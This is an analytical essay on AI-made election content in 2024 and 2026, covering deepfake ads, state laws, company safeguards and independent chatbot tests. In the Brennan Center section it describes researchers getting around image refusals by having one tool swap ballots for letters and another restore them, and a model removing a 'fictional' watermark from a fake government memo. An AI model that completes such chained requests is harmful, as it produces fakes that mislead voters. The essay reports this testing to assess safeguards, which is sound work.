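By the 2026 campaign, AI-made ads were common enough to give voters more reason to doubt what they saw. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) describes one that Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, released against his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. In the ad, an AI-made Talarico spoke about biological sex, God and Christianity. The real Talarico had made similar remarks, but the ad changed some of his words and left out some of the context.

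Some viewers of an ad like this may accept the altered words as Talarico's, while others may learn that the speaker is synthetic and wrongly conclude that he never said anything of the kind. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own.

Kreps also said that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Persily told Walker that the main harm would come from bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. Both were describing a risk, and Walker's article includes no example of voters rejecting a genuine recording and no survey showing that they had become more likely to do so. The article is evidence that experts still shared Lawson's concern in 2026, but not that voters had started to doubt real material because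 of AI.

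## Lessons for later elections and for AI rules

Lawson gave his advice in February 2024, nine months before the vote. His colleagues Latkowski and Schiller wrote their lessons for Aspen after the vote, based on what had happened.

Lawson told Peabody that election officials, journalists and technology companies worked too separately, and that someone had to bring them together and focus them on the most serious risks. He also advised building well-known sources of voting information, promoting trusted community voices, not relying on detection tools and not publicising fakes.

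In Aspen Digital's review, Latkowski and Schiller credited "collaboration and early intervention" with raising awareness and preventing some harm. They also argued, drawing on Kapoor and Narayanan's study of 78 cases, that reducing people's desire for misinformation does far more good than focusing on how AI produces it. Lawson had not drawn this lesson, which applies better to political rumours than to false voting instructions, since those can mislead people who only want to know where to vote.

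### Aspen's checklist for deepfakes

In 2024, Aspen's advisory council turned this kind of advice into three checklists, on local voter suppression, foreign-language propaganda and deepfakes. The deepfake checklist, Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures*, covers cases such as fake audio of a state's chief election official plotting to change vote totals. The table lists its main requests.

| Group | What Aspen asked them to do |
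|---|---|
| News media, advocates and civil society | Warn people in advance, identify likely targets such as elderly voters who answer robocalls, and get to know election officials and forensic experts |
| Election administrators | Verify instructions that seem to come from a supervisor, and plan a response to a fake of an official taking a bribe |
| Social media companies | Promote election offices and established news outlets, label content that is probably synthetic, and share signs of influence operations |
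| Messaging services | Prepare a plan for a deepfake crisis, and offer reliable news in the app |
| AI companies | Refuse to alter images or video of public figures, and let trusted partners and platforms report harmful fakes |

The council shared Lawson's doubts about detection. It advised against teaching people to spot deepfakes, because AI is improving too fast for individuals to keep up and the lessons may only make people suspicious. Yet it asked platforms to label synthetic content, which they can do only if they can recognise it. The council made just two requests of messaging services and six of social media companies, although private messages were one of Lawson's main worries.

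All the requests were voluntary, and the checklist set no deadlines and included no way to check who had complied. According to Aspen Digital, the council included staff from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and TikTok. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it also meant that the companies helped decide what Aspen would ask of them.

### Whether preparation kept the harm low

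At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord promising to manage the risks of deceptive AI election content on their platforms. Aspen Digital lists the accord among the steps that companies took with encouragement from Aspen and others. The accord is evidence only of what the companies intended to do. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* notes that some people thought the industry's efforts in 2024 were not enough.

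Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gives the companies more credit. He reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tightened its rules on impersonation and voter targeting around mid-2024. It also used its internal tool Clio to sort users' conversations by topic. Fewer than 1% involved elections, and only a small proportion of the users seeking election information tried to break the rules. Frazier concludes from company reports like this that bad actors had little success. But the figures would be the same if few people had tried to misuse AI, or if those who did had used another company's product. The image requests that Meta refused before the US vote are better evidence that safeguards had an effect.

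The best example of preparation by officials comes from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. When the fake video of an election worker destroying ballots appeared, the county elections board and local police quickly identified it as fraudulent and told the public. R Street Institute explains that officials had to do this themselves because a campaign has an incentive to expose a lie about its own candidate, but nobody has the same incentive to defend the counting of ballots. R Street does not link the county's response to any particular training, so it is unclear whether Aspen's briefing for election officials helped.

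One explanation for the quiet year that doesn't depend on preparation is that mass persuasion is hard, as Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet*. They cite an experiment that showed 2 million persuadable voters eight months of social media ads and found only small effects on turnout. Another experiment removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. Political spending in the 2024 cycle exceeded $15 billion, and if professionals with that much money barely move voters, a prankster with a cloned voice is unlikely to do better.

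Campaigns were also slow to use AI in 2024, and R Street suggests that differing state rules on labels may have made them wary of legal trouble. People who wanted to do harm often didn't need AI. Iranian hackers obtained internal documents from the Trump campaign with familiar techniques such as spearphishing (sending deceptive messages to chosen individuals).

All of these explanations could be partly right. Some states had deepfake laws and others did not, which allows a rough comparison, and R Street found no clear evidence that unlabelled deepfakes were rarer in the states with laws. There was no 2024 election without the accord and the briefings to compare against, but preparation probably helped in particular incidents such as the one in Bucks County. The difficulty of persuasion better explains the overall result, because it limits the effect of fakes even where nobody has prepared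 for them.

### Three policies

Frazier wants lawmakers to make the companies' voluntary measures mandatory. Chief executives change and companies lay off safety staff, so he thinks voters should not have to depend on companies' goodwill. Lawmakers could specify where chatbots send people who ask about voting, and he thinks those destinations should always include the official local election website. He also suggests that lawmakers could require companies to report massive interference efforts to public authorities promptly and in detail. The website rule would be inexpensive and would be useful even if company safeguards made little difference in 2024. The case for mandating the rest is weaker, since Frazier relies on the companies' own accounts of how well their measures worked.

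R Street Institute prefers to rely on public awareness and free speech. By the end of 2024, 20 states had laws against deceptive AI election content, 15 of them passed that year. Most required a label and set civil penalties for violations, but no enforcement was documented. The closest case was in Indiana, where Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad without the label that state law required. The ad used an altered image of his opponent's rally, in which her supporters seemed to hold signs against gas stoves. Braun's campaign added the label, kept airing the ad and paid no penalty.

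R Street therefore advises states to think carefully before restricting more speech, and notes that foreign propagandists can ignore state law. However, Indiana's law apparently did lead to a label for viewers. Answering falsehoods with true speech also works better for Taylor Swift than for a local candidate like Adrian Perkins. R Street makes an exception for lies about the voting process, which it thinks governments should answer.

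In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay argue that the focus on AI distracts from older and more basic threats, such as voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials, and attacks on journalists and politicians. They are probably right about national elections, where politicians' own lies reached far more people than deepfakes did. But the two kinds of threat overlap. A fake video of a county official taking a bribe could provoke the intimidation they fear, and a well-staffed election office would help against both.

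### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

By the 2026 midterms Lawson worked for OpenAI, which had to put such ideas into practice. The company set out its plans that spring in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and updated them on 20 October. ChatGPT now answered questions about registration, deadlines and polling places with information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles it with state and local officials. The answers linked to official sources. After the polls closed, ChatGPT showed live vote counts from the Associated Press.

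OpenAI also refused political ads and banned the use of its products to mass-produce campaign messages, though campaigns could still use them for work such as planning and translation. It marked its images with SynthID, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, and attached data that records where an image came from. It also offered a public tool to check for both. In October it began turning requests for pictures of election interference into cartoons so that nobody would mistake them for photographs. It gave makers of voting systems and state election authorities free access to models that can find security weaknesses.

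OpenAI acknowledged that provenance markers are not a complete solution. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, notes that a determined person can remove them. The public tool also detects only OpenAI's own images, so a picture it doesn't flag could still be a fake made with another company's software.

Much of this resembles Lawson's advice from 2024, but there is little on record about his part in it, and OpenAI does not name him in its announcement. He may well have helped to shape the plans, given his product policy job and his public comments for the company on the midterms. The resemblance is weak evidence that he did, because, according to Frazier, OpenAI published an election plan in January 2024, before Lawson joined the company, and directed users to trusted sources that year.

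Lawson's employer, OpenAI, also has a stake in how people see the problem. Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* reports that AI companies faced widespread criticism in 2024 over chatbots that gave inaccurate election information. OpenAI benefits if lawmakers decide that voluntary safeguards are now enough. It supports two Senate bills, one against knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates and another requiring voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content. The bills may still be worth passing, but statements by OpenAI, or by Lawson on its behalf, are poor evidence about whether the company needs stricter rules.

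### The Brennan Center's chatbot tests

Independent tests are more useful. Between February and August 2026 the Brennan Center tested six chatbots. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) lists them as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Sonar. The researchers wrote false claims based on election deniers' biographies and social media feeds, then checked whether the chatbots would endorse them. All six consistently declined, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. Ahmed, one of the researchers, describes Claude wrongly stating that ballots are counted only when party observers are present.

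The results for images, video and audio were much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, an image and video generator, made a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back at their request.

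Most chatbots failed to recognise even fakes they had made. California then began requiring companies to attach provenance data to AI images and offer free detection tools, but the chatbots failed again when the researchers retested them. Lawson's advice not to rely on detection was still sound more than two years after he gave it.

When the Brennan Center repeated its image requests in October, ChatGPT consistently produced cartoons. In the first round, its faster version had removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, although the slower version had refused. Other companies' safeguards had weakened. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. This supports Frazier's case for common rules, because people who can't get an image from ChatGPT can use another tool. However,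 the tests did not measure how many people used these tools to deceive voters.

### Voting information from chatbots

Lawson's advice to build trusted sources of voting information also held up well. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, asked AI tools when, where and how to vote, and who could vote. Bode and Groome report that most answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time. At those rates, a voter who asked four such questions would have roughly a one in five to one in four chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the errors were independent. Lawson had worried about propaganda aimed at people who do not speak English. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, so some of these people were getting worse information even without propaganda.

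Other studies found different error rates because they used different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In tests by the States United Democracy Center covering Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, errors fell to zero in 2026, according to CyberScoop. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The center also found that AI platforms sent voters to their state's official election website in less than half of nearly 1,000 responses.

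Both studies began before ChatGPT's link to Democracy Works went live, so they cannot show whether the link solved the problem. Few voters depended on chatbots anyway. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election.

### AI advertising in the midterms

Campaigns stopped being cautious about AI in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that they spent $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this spending rose more than 3,000-fold and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million is still only a little over 1% of what the whole 2024 cycle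 cost.

Many of the ads were obvious fantasy. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator. Both lost. Other ads attributed false or altered words to an opponent, as Ken Paxton's did to James Talarico in the Texas Senate race. Many ads did not disclose their use of AI, which Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame on the patchwork of state rules. There was still no federal law on AI in elections.

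Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and he won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also reports that after heavy losses across the country, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The effect of the AI ads is hard to judge because Republicans ran most of them in a bad year for the party. The ads might have helped a little, done nothing or put voters off.

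The midterms are still useful evidence about 2024. If campaigns' caution had been the main thing keeping AI from disrupting elections, a 3,000-fold rise in spending should have had some visible effect. None appeared, which fits better with Simon and Altay's view that persuasion is hard. The result also gives some support to Aspen's lesson that supply matters less than demand, at least for advertising. The midterms provide little evidence about false voting instructions sent by phone or text, which ad trackers do not count.

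Talarico's campaign also complicates Lawson's advice not to publicise fakes. In one of his own ads, Talarico walked past television sets playing the Republican attacks and denied them one by one. Shuham reports that another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Ignoring the attacks would have made little sense, since his opponents were already paying to show them to Texans. Lawson was speaking to journalists, and his advice is still reasonable for a fake that few people have seen, but it doesn't help much once a campaign has bought airtime.

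### Contact between companies and election officials

On election day, Newton (2026) described in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* how leading AI companies were reviving "an old playbook". A war room can respond quickly to a fake that someone reports, but a county clerk has to know whom to call. Lawson and Aspen tried to solve this problem in 2024 by urging companies and officials to get to know one another before a crisis.

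Researchers who met at Georgetown University days before the midterms thought the problem was still unsolved. In Bode and Groome's account of the meeting, written after the vote, Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology described a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials. Many officials lacked access to useful tools, and those who had access often lacked the skills or time to use them. OpenAI had offered briefings through the national associations of state election officials, but thousands of local offices run elections, and a briefing for state leaders may never reach them. Lia Merivaki, a professor at Washington State University, advised states and local governments to set their own rules while there was no federal law. Lawson's call for early contact was therefore still good advice in 2026, mainly because so much work remained before 2028.
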